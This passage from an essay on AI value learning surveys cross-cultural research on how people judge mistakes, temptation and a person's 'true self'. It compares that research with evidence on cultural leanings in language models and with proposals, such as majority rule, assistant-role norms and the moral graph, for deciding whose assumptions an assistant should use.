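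## How far do people agree about error, temptation and endorsement?

If nearly everyone agreed on whether Ana's breakfast decision or her evening one should take priority, a chatbot could settle the matter by giving the common answer. Armstrong's case for learning normative assumptions from text needs such agreement, because it starts from the claim that people model one another in much the same way. Psychologists, economists and anthropologists have tested parts of that claim, with mixed results.

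Armstrong and Mindermann collected some of the contrary evidence themselves. They argue that any reasonable account of a person depends on choices that differ between cultures, between people in the same culture, and within one person over time. For example, people's answers about their own values can change with the order of the questions. An account of Ana's values therefore also contains information about whoever gave it, such as where they grew up and how they were asked. This is one reason Armstrong and Mindermann don't simply let people judge their own rationality.

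Yet they also hold that people must share normative assumptions. Both claims can be true if people agree about some kinds of cases and disagree about others.

### Mistakes that people defend

Economists have argued since the 1950s about whether one common pattern of choices is a mistake. Imagine a lottery with 100 tickets, in which you choose between a safe and a risky set of prizes. (The amounts are invented.)

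| Option | Tickets 1–20 | Tickets 21–25 | Tickets 26–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, with €10 on the other tickets | €10 | €10 | €10 |
| Risky, with €10 on the other tickets | €15 | €0 | €10 |
| Safe, with nothing on the other tickets | €10 | €10 | €0 |
| Risky, with nothing on the other tickets | €15 | €0 | €0 |

Many people take the safe option when tickets 26 to 100 pay €10, since it guarantees a prize, but the risky one when those tickets pay nothing. This breaks the sure-thing principle, which holds that tickets paying the same under both options shouldn't affect the choice. If $u(x)$ is how much a person values winning $x$ euros, then preferring the guaranteed €10 means that

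$$0.25\,u(10) + 0.75\,u(10) > 0.20\,u(15) + 0.05\,u(0) + 0.75\,u(10)$$

Replacing $0.75\,u(10)$ with $0.75\,u(0)$ on both sides gives the choice in which tickets 26 to 100 pay nothing. Both sides change by the same amount, so the safe option should still have the higher expected utility.

The French economist Maurice Allais thought it was reasonable to break the principle. The American statistician Leonard Savage had made it part of his theory of rational choice, but he broke it himself when Allais gave him such a problem in Paris in 1952. Savage then changed his answers and said he had made an error.

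Slovic and Tversky (1974) tried to settle the dispute by giving 29 people the argument against whatever they had chosen, then letting them choose again. Breaking the principle remained the most common pattern. The sample was small and the choices were hypothetical, but experimenters at the University of Osnabrück later repeated the test with 147 people and real payments. At first, 60 people broke the principle, and 32 of them switched to following it after reading the case for it. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 broke it after reading Allais's case. At the end, 61 people broke the principle, 50 of them in the way Allais defended.

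People support the principle more when they consider it in the abstract. Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which principles they wanted their choices to follow, and 83% accepted this one. Three quarters of those people then broke it. When they saw the conflict, 34% of them changed their choices and 16% gave up the principle.

The economist Itzhak Gilboa has suggested judging whether a choice is irrational by whether the person regrets it once someone explains the problem. This test works well for the question about Linda the bank teller. With Allais's lotteries, the same choices count as an error for one person and a considered preference for another. The result may also depend on who explains the problem, since the Osnabrück experimenters showed each person only the case against their own choices.

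### When a mistake counts as an excuse

People can also explain the same behaviour differently. Miller (1984), whom Armstrong and Mindermann cite, found that Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. She attributed this to different ideas of what a person is, rather than to differences in information, experience or thinking.

*Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016) reports the largest experiment on how people treat mistakes and intentions. The researchers told stories to 322 people in ten societies. Eight were small-scale communities, including hunter-gatherers and herders, and two were Western (Los Angeles and rural Storozhnitsa, in Ukraine). In one story, a man takes somebody's bag from a market, either on purpose or because he thinks it is his own. Others involved a punch,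 a poisoned well and a forbidden food. Participants rated how bad the act was, whether the man deserved punishment and what others would think of him.

On average, acting on purpose or with a motive multiplied the odds of a harsher rating by five. If 30% of people called an accident "very bad", we would expect about 68% to say the same of the deliberate act. Intention multiplied the odds by 20 for theft but by only 1.5 for eating the forbidden food, and that smaller increase could be due to chance.

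The effect of intention also varied between societies. In the statistical model, the factor is about 3 in a society one standard deviation below the average and about 8 in a society one standard deviation above it. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa. It made no significant difference overall on the Fijian island of Yasawa or among the Himba, who herd cattle in Namibia. But with only about 30 people per society, the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

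In another set of stories, a man hits someone for a different reason each time. In one, he wrongly believes he is breaking up a fight. People in Los Angeles largely excused him, while people on Yasawa didn't excuse him at all. The two groups were similarly divided over a man with a history of mental illness.

A later study by McNamara and colleagues (2019) supports the finding about Yasawa. Indigenous islanders judged accidental harm more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent or North Americans did. The islanders also responded more strongly to a prompt to consider what the person in the story was thinking, which suggests they can take intentions into account but may not do so by default.

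Barrett himself now warns against ranking whole cultures by how much they care about intentions. Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue in *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?* that every society ignores intentions in some situations. Americans ignore them when they judge speeding, and they think a company should pay for an injury that nobody at the company could have foreseen. People may also agree that reasonable mistakes are excusable but disagree about which mistakes are reasonable. Someone who depends on scarce water may think it reckless to put anything in a well, even something that looks harmless. American courts have disagreed about whether it is negligent to skip a precaution that few people take.

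Barrett and Saxe also cite the 2016 study's finding that the variance between societies was about twice as large for how harshly they judged each kind of act as for how much weight they gave to intention. This is weaker support than it seems, because the ratings of each kind of act include both deliberate and accidental cases. A more relevant finding is that the effect of intention varied about as much between kinds of act as between societies (variances of 0.25 and 0.26).

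These results are all about blame, which matters less to a helper than knowing what happened. A Yasawa islander may understand that the man misread the fight and still think he deserves punishment. Barrett and colleagues found that participants' moral ratings clustered separately from their ratings of what happened in the story. A helper has to know whether Ana lost track of time, but not to decide whether that excuses her. The study found wide disagreement about what a mistake excuses, but people may still agree about who has made one.

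Whether people trust what others say about their own reasons matters more to a helper. The anthropologist Rumsey studied the Ku Waru people of highland Papua New Guinea. In legal disputes, they almost never attribute a specific thought to someone else, and they argue that only God can know a person's reasons. Barrett and Saxe accept Rumsey's explanation that this reflects wariness about lying, rather than a lack of interest in other minds. A listener with that attitude would learn little from Ana's remark that she wishes she could stop staying up late.

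### When people don't choose what they like

To infer someone's values from their choices, an observer has to assume a link between what people like and what they choose. *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?* (Savani, Markus and Conner, 2008) compared this link in six studies of students in Mumbai and northern California. The Indian students came from middle- and upper-class families and were used to choosing among many brands.

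Indian and American students formed preferences about equally easily. In the first study, 90 Indians and 88 Americans rated pictures of shirts, cups and other everyday items at similar speeds. When they rated the items again, the Indians repeated their earlier rating 60% of the time and the Americans 63%.

The groups differed more when they had to choose. Savani and colleagues had 30 students from each country rate items and then choose from sets of four. The Americans picked their highest-rated item 73% of the time and the Indians 63%, a large difference compared with the variation between students ($d = 0.90$). In another study, students rated five real pens and chose one to keep. Of the 49 Americans, 84% chose the pen they had rated highest, compared with 62% of the 60 Indians.

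Suppose an observer applies the Boltzmann rule to the pens. If a student's favourite is worth $\Delta$ more than each of the other four, the chance of choosing it is

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta\Delta}}{e^{\beta\Delta} + 4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \beta\Delta = \ln\frac{4P}{1-P}$$

$\beta\Delta$ is about 3.0 for the Americans and 1.9 for the Indians. An observer who used the same $\beta$ for everyone would conclude that the Americans preferred their favourite pens by a margin about 60% larger than the Indians did. But the Indian students' ratings of the five pens were further apart ($d = 0.43$), which suggests the opposite. People in the two countries may use rating scales differently, but the choices alone would still mislead the observer about what the students had said.

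The observer could give the Indian students a lower $\beta$, which treats them as less reliable at getting what they want. Or the observer could add other people's expectations to the reward function, so that a student who passes over a favourite pen may be doing exactly what they value. This is the same decision as whether to put Ana's impatience in the planner or the reward, and the observer can't settle it from the choices here either.

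Savani and colleagues favour the explanation that North Americans learn to act on their own preferences, while Indians learn that acting well can mean holding them back. The pen study didn't measure what students were thinking when they passed over their favourites. But they did test whether Indian students felt they didn't deserve the most valuable pen, using another 102 students. What a student thought a pen cost didn't predict the choice, and 67% took their favourite, close to the earlier figure.

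A follow-up, *When norms loom larger than the self* (Savani, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2015), supports the idea that expectations matter but changes the explanation. Both Americans and Indians thought that most people would disapprove of someone who chose mainly by their own preferences. But when experimenters drew attention to norms, only the Indians changed how closely their choices followed their preferences. Encouraging them to act against norms brought their choices closer to what they liked. A single value of $\beta$ for Indian participants would therefore be wrong in at least some situations.

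People may also differ in how much they mind having a choice overridden. In the 2008 research, an experimenter sometimes took back the pen a student had just chosen and gave them another. The American students liked these replacements much less than pens they had chosen themselves ($d = 1.01$), while the Indian students liked both equally. When the experimenter picked a pen for the student at the start, the Americans again liked it less ($d = 0.77$) and the Indians didn't. If the same is true of other choices, an app that locks at eleven could help two people sleep equally well but bother only one of them.

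People differ even on which actions count as choices. *What counts as a choice?* (Savani, Markus and colleagues, 2010) found in five studies that Americans were more likely than Indians to describe actions as choices, whether the actions were their own or someone else's. Indians were more likely to do so when an action involved responding to other people than when it did not. An American might see a choice each time Ana lets another episode start, while an Indian might see one mainly on the nights when she stays up because her sister wants company. A method that infers values from choices first needs a rule for which actions to count.

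### Whose values decide the true self

To tell whether Ana is giving in to temptation or doing what she endorses, an observer has to decide which of her conflicting wishes reflects who she really is. Psychologists have studied such judgments by asking people about a person's "true self", the deepest and most essential part of who someone is. The answers depend heavily on what the observer thinks is good.

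Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) described a man whose feelings conflict with his considered beliefs. In one version, he feels a strong distaste for homosexuality but concludes on reflection that it is acceptable. In the other, he wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that it is wrong. Liberals tended to say that the belief belonged to his true self only when it was accepting, and conservatives only when it was disapproving. If people identified the true self with reflection, both groups would have sided with his belief in both versions.

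The same thing happens when people decide what someone values. Newman, De Freitas and Knobe (2014), in *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment*, discuss a story about Jim, who believes in racial equality but sometimes feels a pull towards discrimination and acts on it. People tend to say he doesn't value discrimination. When Jim is instead a convinced racist who sometimes feels a pull towards equality, they tend to say he values equality. In both versions he wishes the pull would go away, so on Frankfurt's account he endorses neither pull.

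Judgements about weakness of will, which are close to judgements about temptation, also show this pattern. *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self* (De Freitas, Sarkissian and colleagues, 2018) used a story about John, a professional assassin. In one version, he decides to quit, but the next day the money tempts him and he kills again. In the other, he decides to carry on, but the feeling that killing is wrong leads him to look for a peaceful job. Both times he abandons a plan that he still thinks is best. The experiment tested this story and one other on 280 Americans, who were much more likely to see weakness of will when the person gave in to the bad impulse. Even the most misanthropic participants, of whom there were fewer than 30, showed a gap of almost four points on a seven-point scale in the same direction.

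A large replication supports the main finding but not the original effect sizes. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated two of the three studies by Newman, Bloom and Knobe with 803 Americans; the original two had 130 and 201 participants. In one study, people read about someone who had changed for better or worse and said whether the change came from the person's true self. About 65% said it did when the person had stopped being an alcoholic, compared with about 35% when the person had become one. Whether the change was good, bad or neutral accounted for 20% of the relevant variation in answers ($\eta^2_p = 0.20$), down from 39% in the original.

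This was only a tendency, since participants attributed an average of 2.7 out of four good changes to the true self and 2.1 out of four bad ones. The story about a romantic partner showed no clear difference. In the published counts for the story about a boss, participants attributed the bad change to the true self more often than the good one.

The political difference was much larger than in the original. Participants read about changes in a liberal direction, such as from denying global warming to supporting the environment, and in a conservative direction, such as from atheism to religion. They then rated, on a nine-point scale, how far the person's true self had emerged:

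| Participants | Liberal changes | Conservative changes |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

The interaction between participants' politics and the direction of the change had an effect size of 0.35, compared with 0.04 in 2014. Lee and Feldman let people call themselves independent, so their liberal and conservative groups may have been more clearly defined. Some of the "liberal" changes, such as from greed to generosity, would also appeal to many conservatives, which may be why conservatives rated those changes fairly high. Lee and Feldman didn't repeat the study of the conflicted man, the experiment closest to Ana's case, so it still needs a replication of this size.

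People in other countries also tend to see the true self as good. De Freitas and colleagues gave the stories about people changing to participants in the United States, Colombia, Singapore and Russia. In all four countries, people attributed good changes to the true self more often than bad or neutral ones, with effect sizes of 0.38, 0.29, 0.27 and 0.29. The analysis covered 551 people after an attention check removed 161, including 68 of the 170 in Singapore. The participants outside the United States came from universities, so they may be more alike than the general populations of their countries.

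Some researchers doubt that people believe everyone has a good true self. In Cognition and Culture's *'True self' Journal Club*, Umbres gives the vilification of Roma and Jews as a counterexample. But De Freitas and colleagues cite research in which people attributed a good true self even to members of groups they disliked.

If that finding holds up, people agree about the form of the judgement but not its content. Let $d$ stand for each of a person's conflicting desires, and $V_o(d)$ for how good observer $o$ thinks it is to act on that desire. A simplified version of the rule that people seem to follow is

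$$\text{true self}_o = \arg\max_d V_o(d)$$

Under this rule, the observer chooses whichever desire they think is best. A liberal and a conservative can apply it to the conflicted man and reach opposite answers because they use different values for $V_o$. When someone writes that Ana isn't being true to herself, we may learn as much about the writer's view of sleep and leisure as about Ana. But the experiments mostly involved plain moral questions, so the effect may be weaker for everyday habits.

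People may also disagree about whether an inconsistent person needs a single answer. *Self-consistency in Bicultural Persons* reviews research in which East Asians' descriptions of themselves varied more with who was present than North Americans' did. East Asians were also more likely than North Americans to hold contradictory views of themselves. If Ana thought of herself this way, she might not feel that either her morning self or her evening self had to be the real one.

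### Where people agree

People agree most readily when almost any set of values would give the same answer, such as that someone should put out a fire. Nearly all of the ten societies in the study by Barrett and colleagues largely excused the man for hitting someone in self-defence, or to reach a bucket to put out a fire. The odds of a harsher rating were 25 times as high when he hit someone for one of the other reasons studied. Even people on Yasawa accepted these two excuses.

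People probably agree about simple slips too. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) studied beliefs about incest in Madagascar, where people expect it to bring disaster even if the couple didn't know they were related. The same people still distinguish slips from deliberate wrongs in other cases. If someone breaks a neighbour's bucket by accident, an apology and compensation are enough, but doing it on purpose leads to a village assembly and a further penalty.

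Observers seem just as likely to agree about Armstrong's own examples, the red-faced man who shouts and punches and the drunk who can't follow a plan, although none of these experiments tested them. An observer only has to recognise an emotion or a loss of ability. Observers should also agree that regret reveals a mistake when it follows a discovery, as with Ana's $15 video plan, but they may not agree when she has learned nothing new and simply feels differently in the morning.

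Small changes to Ana's evening show where agreement is likely to give out. These are predictions from the experiments, not results.

| What happens at eleven | What observers would probably agree on | What they could still dispute |
|---|---|---|
| She sits on the remote and starts another episode | She didn't mean to | Almost nothing |
| Her clock is an hour slow | She misjudged the time | Whether this excuses her for being late to work |
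| She never looks at the clock | She lost track of time | Whether she was careless or had chosen not to look |
| Her sister asks her to stay up | She put her sister's wish before sleep | Whether she sacrificed her own preference or acted on it |
| She knows the time, watches, and regrets it at breakfast | She has two conflicting wishes | Which wish is really hers |

In the first two rows, a fact about Ana determines what went wrong, and a better clock would fix the problem in the second. In the last two, observers could know everything she did and said and still disagree about what she wanted.

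## Whose assumptions does a model inherit, and can it choose among them?

Suppose nobody in Ana's community admits at breakfast to enjoying a late night, because it would sound smug in front of people who had to get up early. They complain instead, out of politeness. In private, though, they write about their evenings as the best part of the day. A language model trained on their writing might start with a prior of 0.20 for error, 0.20 for temptation and 0.60 for endorsement (these numbers are also invented). It would predict that Ana will say she wishes she could stop staying up late, whichever reading is true.

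The remark then gives the model no evidence, so endorsement remains the most likely explanation, at 0.60. If the model instead inherits assumptions from writers who took such remarks seriously, the same nights and remark give temptation a probability of 0.80.

The two communities differ in what they expect of people who stay up late, and also in how they take the remark. Either difference could occur without the other:

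| Prior from | How people take the remark | Error | Temptation | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First community | As a real wish | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| First community | As politeness | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Second community | As a real wish | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
| Second community | As politeness | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |

Endorsement leads only in the last row. A model that had learned what Ana's neighbours think of late nights but not how they talk at breakfast would still conclude she was giving in to temptation.

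The amount of text from each community also matters if the model doesn't know where Ana lives. Suppose 90% of the text comes from the first community, and the model uses that share as the probability that Ana belongs there. If people in the second community make the remark 80% of the time, the model would assign a probability of 0.73 to temptation and 0.11 to endorsement.

### Whose opinions models share

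The earliest evidence about real models comes from GPT-3 before any tuning on ratings. Johnson et al. (2026), in *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, had a 2021 version summarise laws, speeches and philosophical works from several cultures. Its summaries presented Australia's firearm policy as a threat to liberty and a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel as a call for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents, which many countries had negotiated, stayed closer to the originals. The study relies mostly on interpreting examples, but it suggests that pretraining alone can produce an American slant.

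Two studies of tuned models then made the finding well known. Atari and colleagues (2023) found that models' answers resembled those of people in Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. Tao and colleagues (2024) compared five GPT models with national surveys. They found all five closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries, according to *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026).

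Newer models still show the same pattern. In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) compared the answers of ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4, with those of 50,116 European Social Survey respondents. They asked each model 47 questions, 20 times each, and used its most common answers. The models' answers were closer to those of richer and better educated people, and to those of people in more Western countries. A person's country explained about as much of the variation in closeness as 15 social characteristics combined, and using both explained substantially more than using either alone.

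Developers' nationality doesn't explain the lean. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025) compared models with countries using a questionnaire that scores six dimensions of culture, such as individualism, from 0 to 100. The distance between a model and a country was the sum of the differences in their scores. When prompted in English, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States and GPT-5 was 76.75. Neither came within 120 points of China, the limit for a loose match, when the researchers wrote in Chinese or told the model to answer as a Chinese person would. GPT-4.1 was more flexible, coming within 89.25 points of China when prompted in Chinese. The questions asked how "the average person" feels, so they measured what models assume about people in general as well as the models' own opinions.

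Models' values may also be unusually close to what people say they ought to value. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that most leading models match the profile closest to the socially approved extreme, which is found in only 10.5% of people in the World Values Survey. If that carries over to judgements about other people, a model would tend to treat the respectable values Ana expresses in the morning as her real ones.

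Asking a model a question in a different language changes its answers, but doesn't reliably bring them closer to the values of that language's speakers. *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (2026) gave models 1,623 prompts and had another model rate how well the replies suited Arab culture on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5 scored 3.62 in Arabic, 3.18 in English and 2.99 in Chinese. An Arab user who writes in English therefore gets less suitable replies, even though their values are the same. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) also found that models judged the same moral situation differently in different languages, without reliably matching the values of each language's speakers.

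### Whether these tests measure anything stable

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, argue that the results of such studies often depend more on the questionnaire's format than on the model. They put 180 survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then reversed the order of the answer options or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often shifted the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries.

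The same thing happened when the models compared job applications that differed in tone, such as individualist or collectivist. Asking the models to give reasons before rating the applications changed several of their preferences. The biggest change was in the preference between long-term and short-term thinking, which is the closest of these to Ana's problem. Khan and colleagues also re-examined a finding from *Utility Engineering* that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. When GPT-4o was allowed to answer that it had no preference, it gave that answer in every comparison.

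*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) also finds the Western lean but attributes it mainly to the test, which consists of ten questions in English. If training text caused the lean, a model tuned on Arabic text should move towards Arab values. AceGPT-7B, a small model tuned this way, did not, and most of its answers were too irregular to place on the map.

These criticisms rule out any precise statement such as "GPT-5 has American values". They are weaker against the general pattern, since the lean appears in several surveys and in models from several companies. But the surveys share a format, and Khan and colleagues acknowledge that models may be consistent in circumstances they didn't test.

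### How models explain the same behaviour

A survey answer about religion or democracy doesn't show how a model would explain a broken promise. A few studies come closer, because they have models explain what somebody did or decide whose wishes should count.

Some studies examine whether models explain behaviour by a person's character or by the situation. An observer who looks to character may attribute Ana's late nights to weakness, while another would attribute them to a long working day. The best-known result is from Lu, Song and Zhang (2025), as summarised by MIT Sloan. GPT and ERNIE, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, gave more weight to relationships and context when the researchers wrote in Chinese, and more to independence and analysis when they wrote in English.

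In *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms*, Hu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o and ERNIE 4.5 a story about a worker who was always late and asked them to rate ten possible reasons. The models favoured individual reasons when prompted in English and collective ones when prompted in Chinese, as studies of people would suggest. On other tasks, the effect of language disappeared or reversed.

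Sun and Wang (2025), in *The fragility of “cultural tendencies” in LLMs*, tried to reproduce Lu, Song and Zhang's finding with eight models and 30 stories about people's behaviour. They found no overall effect of language, though it did affect three of the models. However, they told the models to answer as an average Chinese person in both languages, which may have hidden part of the effect. Together, the three studies suggest that language can influence how a model explains lateness, but that the effect is too unreliable to predict in any given case.

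A study of abusive relationships comes nearest to Ana's problem, because the same acts could express either care or control. *Same violence, different answer* (2026) had models respond in nine languages to accounts of a controlling partner, while varying the motive that the partner gave. The motive affected whether the models called the behaviour control more in some languages than in others. When the partner seemed more distressed, the models named control more often (73% of the time instead of 65%), by a similar amount in all nine languages. Protection was weakest in Arabic, Hindi and Chinese. Local culture doesn't fully explain this, because Hebrew was among the languages with better protection, even though the cultural measures placed it next to Arabic. So a model can interpret the same partner's behaviour differently for two women because they wrote in different languages.

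The closest evidence on temptation is old. *Can LLMs Capture Human Preferences?* (2023) had an early GPT model choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones in 22 languages. The model was slightly more patient in languages such as German and Mandarin, whose grammar marks the future less strictly. The estimated discount rates had 95% intervals of 1.72 to 1.95 for those languages and 1.95 to 2.21 for the others. All the rates were much higher than people's. We also can't infer from a model's patience whether it would call Ana's impatience a failing.

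*Whose Norms?* (2026) also bears on endorsement, because it sets what a community expects against what a person wants. Instruction tuning moved Llama, and to a lesser extent Qwen, towards the person's preference, but moved DeepSeek and Mistral towards the cultural norm. Each developer's post-training had therefore changed how much weight its model gave to each, perhaps without anyone intending it.

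The dilemmas in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) show how hard such cases can be. In one, an eldest child could take a job abroad, but relatives say it is the child's duty to stay and care for ageing parents. Leaving may be a temptation if the child shares that belief, but staying may be the mistake if the duty is only pressure from other people. The message includes the community's view and the child's worry about the parents, but not whether the child accepts the duty.

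### One model with many sets of assumptions

Most of these tests examine what models do by default, and a default matters less if anyone can change it. A model that has read both of Ana's communities could learn both sets of assumptions and apply whichever one it is asked for. If $r$ is a reading, $e$ is the evidence and $c$ is a community, the model would calculate

$$P(r \mid e, c) \propto P(r \mid c)\, P(e \mid r, c)$$

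Setting $c$ to the first community gives 0.80 for temptation, and setting it to the second gives 0.60 for endorsement. Each answer is correct by that community's standards. On this view, the conflicting assumptions in the text are not a defect, because a model with only one set would interpret fewer people correctly.

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this ability on 101 questions from the World Values Survey. They asked each question in the local language, then told the model which country the user was from, then had it answer as if it came from that country, and finally had it predict how someone from there would answer. They measured the distance between the model's answer and people's real answers on a scale from 0 to 1.

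Asking for a prediction of people's answers worked best for three of the four models. It reduced GPT-5.4's average distance from those answers by about a fifth, from 0.343 to 0.270. Some of the remaining distance was unavoidable, because the model gave one answer to each question while the people in any country gave several. Changing only the language made no useful difference, and telling GPT-5.4 where the user came from reduced the distance by only 0.007. GPT-5.4 could therefore predict people's answers considerably better than it reflected them in its replies to those people.

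The predictions improved most for countries such as Jordan, Egypt, India and China, and on subjects such as religion. They improved little for Britain, Canada and the United States, where the default answers needed smaller, subtler corrections. Models seem to have learned the broad differences between countries better than the finer ones. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, an instruction about culture also raised GPT-5's score in Arabic from 3.62 to 4.15 and Gemini 3.1's from 3.92 to 4.57.

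Khan and colleagues found much less flexibility in older models. When they told models to answer as people from 15 countries, the gap between the models' answers and real people's answers was on average 6.14 times the gap between people in different countries. Prompts optimised on real answers cut the ratio to 1.94, so people's answers were still closer, on average, to those of people in another country than to a model's imitation of them.

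So the ability is real and seems to be improving, but these tests measure it on opinions. They don't show whether a model could explain a broken promise first by one community's standards and then by another's, though nothing in principle prevents it.

But somebody has to set $c$. Ana may have grown up in the second community, work in the first and write to her assistant in English. A developer could set it by her language, her birthplace or the people she lives with now. Each rule assumes something about whose standards should apply to her. Her behaviour can't confirm that assumption, because both sets fit everything she has done.

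Suppose the developer lets Ana choose, and she says she wants to live by her mother's standards. That may be a sincere request in the first community, but in the second it may be what any polite daughter would say. To interpret her answer, the helper needs another assumption about which community's manners apply, and that assumption will need support too.

### Whether the regress matters

A regress is vicious if no step can be completed until the next one is. If nobody could interpret Ana before proving which standards to use, and nobody could prove that before proving how to choose between standards, nobody could ever begin. But people interpret each other all the time without proving any of this. They start from the assumptions they grew up with, and sometimes revise them when a friend objects or a prediction fails. The impossibility theorem applies to people too, so a model that needs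 an unproved starting point is no worse off in this respect than Ana's friends.

Some of the disagreement is also factual. People who complain at breakfast out of mere politeness act differently afterward from people who mean it. If Ana takes a free lock when nobody is watching and keeps using it, her complaint was probably sincere. This test assumes that people keep what they want, but both communities may accept it even though they disagree about late nights.

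People can also disagree about how to choose and still agree about what to do. Suppose a lock is worth 2 to Ana if she is giving in to temptation, costs her 3 if she endorses her evenings, and makes no difference if she misjudges the time. Let $w$ be the weight that a helper gives to the first community's assumptions before hearing the remark. With the earlier numbers, and again letting people in the second community make the remark 80% of the time, offering the lock is worthwhile when

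$$w\,(2 \times 0.52 - 3 \times 0.03) > (1-w)\,(3 \times 0.48 - 2 \times 0.16)$$

which means when $w$ is above about 0.54. One helper who sets it at 0.6 and another who sets it at 0.95 may have very different theories of whose standards count, but both would offer the lock. They would have to settle their argument only if one of them put $w$ below 0.54. (The values 2 and 3 are normative assumptions too, and different ones would move the threshold.)

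The regress therefore seems to be a normal part of human judgement, and it gives no special reason to distrust a machine. But the comparison with friends is only partly reassuring, because Ana's friends start from different assumptions and she can argue with them over years. A widely used model applies the same starting assumption to millions of people, many of whom won't know that it made one. If that assumption is wrong for Ana's community, the error affects nearly everyone there at once. So it matters who chooses the assumption and whether the people affected can change it.

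### What each proposal would do for Ana

Researchers have often avoided the choice by leaving the word "values" vague. Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most never define values and use preferences as a stand-in. Using preferences doesn't help with Ana, because her preference changes between breakfast and eleven.

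A developer could follow the majority. If most of the text and most of the raters come from the first community, Ana gets the lock. This is easy to do and will suit most people, but it fails people in the minority and gives them no sign that it has. It can also be hard to say what the majority wants. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that standard training on ratings from many people is equivalent to a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each option points according to its rank. Suppose 51 raters prefer offering the lock, then asking Ana a question, then doing nothing. The other 49 prefer the question, then doing nothing, then the lock. With 2 points for a first place and 1 for a second, the question wins by 149 points to 102, although most raters put the lock first.

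Another possibility is to judge Ana by her own standards, including what she would want if she were better informed. This respects her more than a majority vote does, and it works well if she has only misread a price or a clock. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider it only a partial solution, because people's values can change without becoming better informed, and can adapt to addictive or oppressive surroundings. If Ana has come to love her evenings because of years of autoplay, it is unclear whether that love should count as one of her standards.

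The helper could ask Ana, and she might reveal something it could not learn by watching her, such as that the evening is her only time alone. But if it only asks whether she wants help, she may say yes out of politeness. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found that models choosing among legitimate answers from different cultures leaned towards Nordic and Germanic ones, and it recommends showing people several options along with the values behind them. The helper might show Ana both a lock, to help her keep the promise she made that morning, and a plan for a free hour before dinner, to protect time of her own. The helper would learn more from her choice than from a yes. The main weakness is that she would still choose differently at eleven than at breakfast, so whoever decides when to ask influences the answer.

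If the helper can't tell which reading is right, it could treat all three as possible and choose an action that does little harm under any of them. The table adds a clock to the earlier example and assumes the clock is worth 1 to Ana if she misjudges the time and 0 otherwise.

| Action | If error | If temptation | If endorsement | Expected value, first community's assumptions | Expected value, second community's assumptions |
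|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer the lock | 0 | 2 | −3 | 1.5 | −1.4 |
| Show a clock | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A helper that chose the option with the best worst case would show the clock. This would never do Ana much harm, but if the first community is right about her, it would give up about nine tenths of the possible benefit. Calling this option cautious also assumes that doing nothing is harmless, but if Ana is giving in to temptation, she loses sleep every night that the helper does nothing.

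Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose a different target, the norms that suit an assistant's role. We expect certain things of pharmacists without expecting them to have a complete theory of our good. On their account, a good assistant doesn't presume to know what a person wants. In hard choices it helps the person decide and stays neutral about which option is best, and it recognises that someone's values can take priority over an immediate request. It also respects other people's interests. A general assistant might therefore tell Ana at eleven what she would lose by watching another episode, then leave the decision to her. A sleep coach she had hired could be more insistent, because that is part of its job.

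This is probably the most practical of the proposals for a company, since people can agree on what an assistant should do even when they disagree about what Ana really wants. Its weakness is that the norms can conflict in cases like hers. If sleep is one of her values and the video is only a request, the assistant should favor sleep. If she faces a hard choice between two things she values, it should stay neutral. To tell which norm applies, the assistant has to decide whether she is giving in to temptation, which is the judgment the proposal was meant to avoid.

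Someone also has to write the norms. Today's companies mostly write their own, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want everyone affected to negotiate them. If negotiation fails, they suggest using norms that people would have agreed to, or letting each group run its own system where this does little harm to others. Ana's bedtime affects few other people, so she could have an assistant that follows her own standards. But she would still have to choose between her morning standards and her evening ones.

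The moral graph is the most developed attempt to gather and reconcile values openly. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) had GPT-4 interview 500 Americans about how a chatbot should answer one of three difficult questions. One question came from a parent whose ten-year-old spent all his time at the computer instead of doing homework. To get past slogans, GPT-4 asked participants what they pay attention to when they make such choices themselves. It then wrote each answer on a "values card" that the participant could correct.

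GPT-4 next wrote short stories in which someone moved from one card's value to another's, and participants said whether that person had become wiser. If most of them agreed, the graph gained an arrow from the first value to the second. The values were then ranked with PageRank, a method designed for web pages, which passes support along the arrows. If people think B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, some of A's support reaches C.

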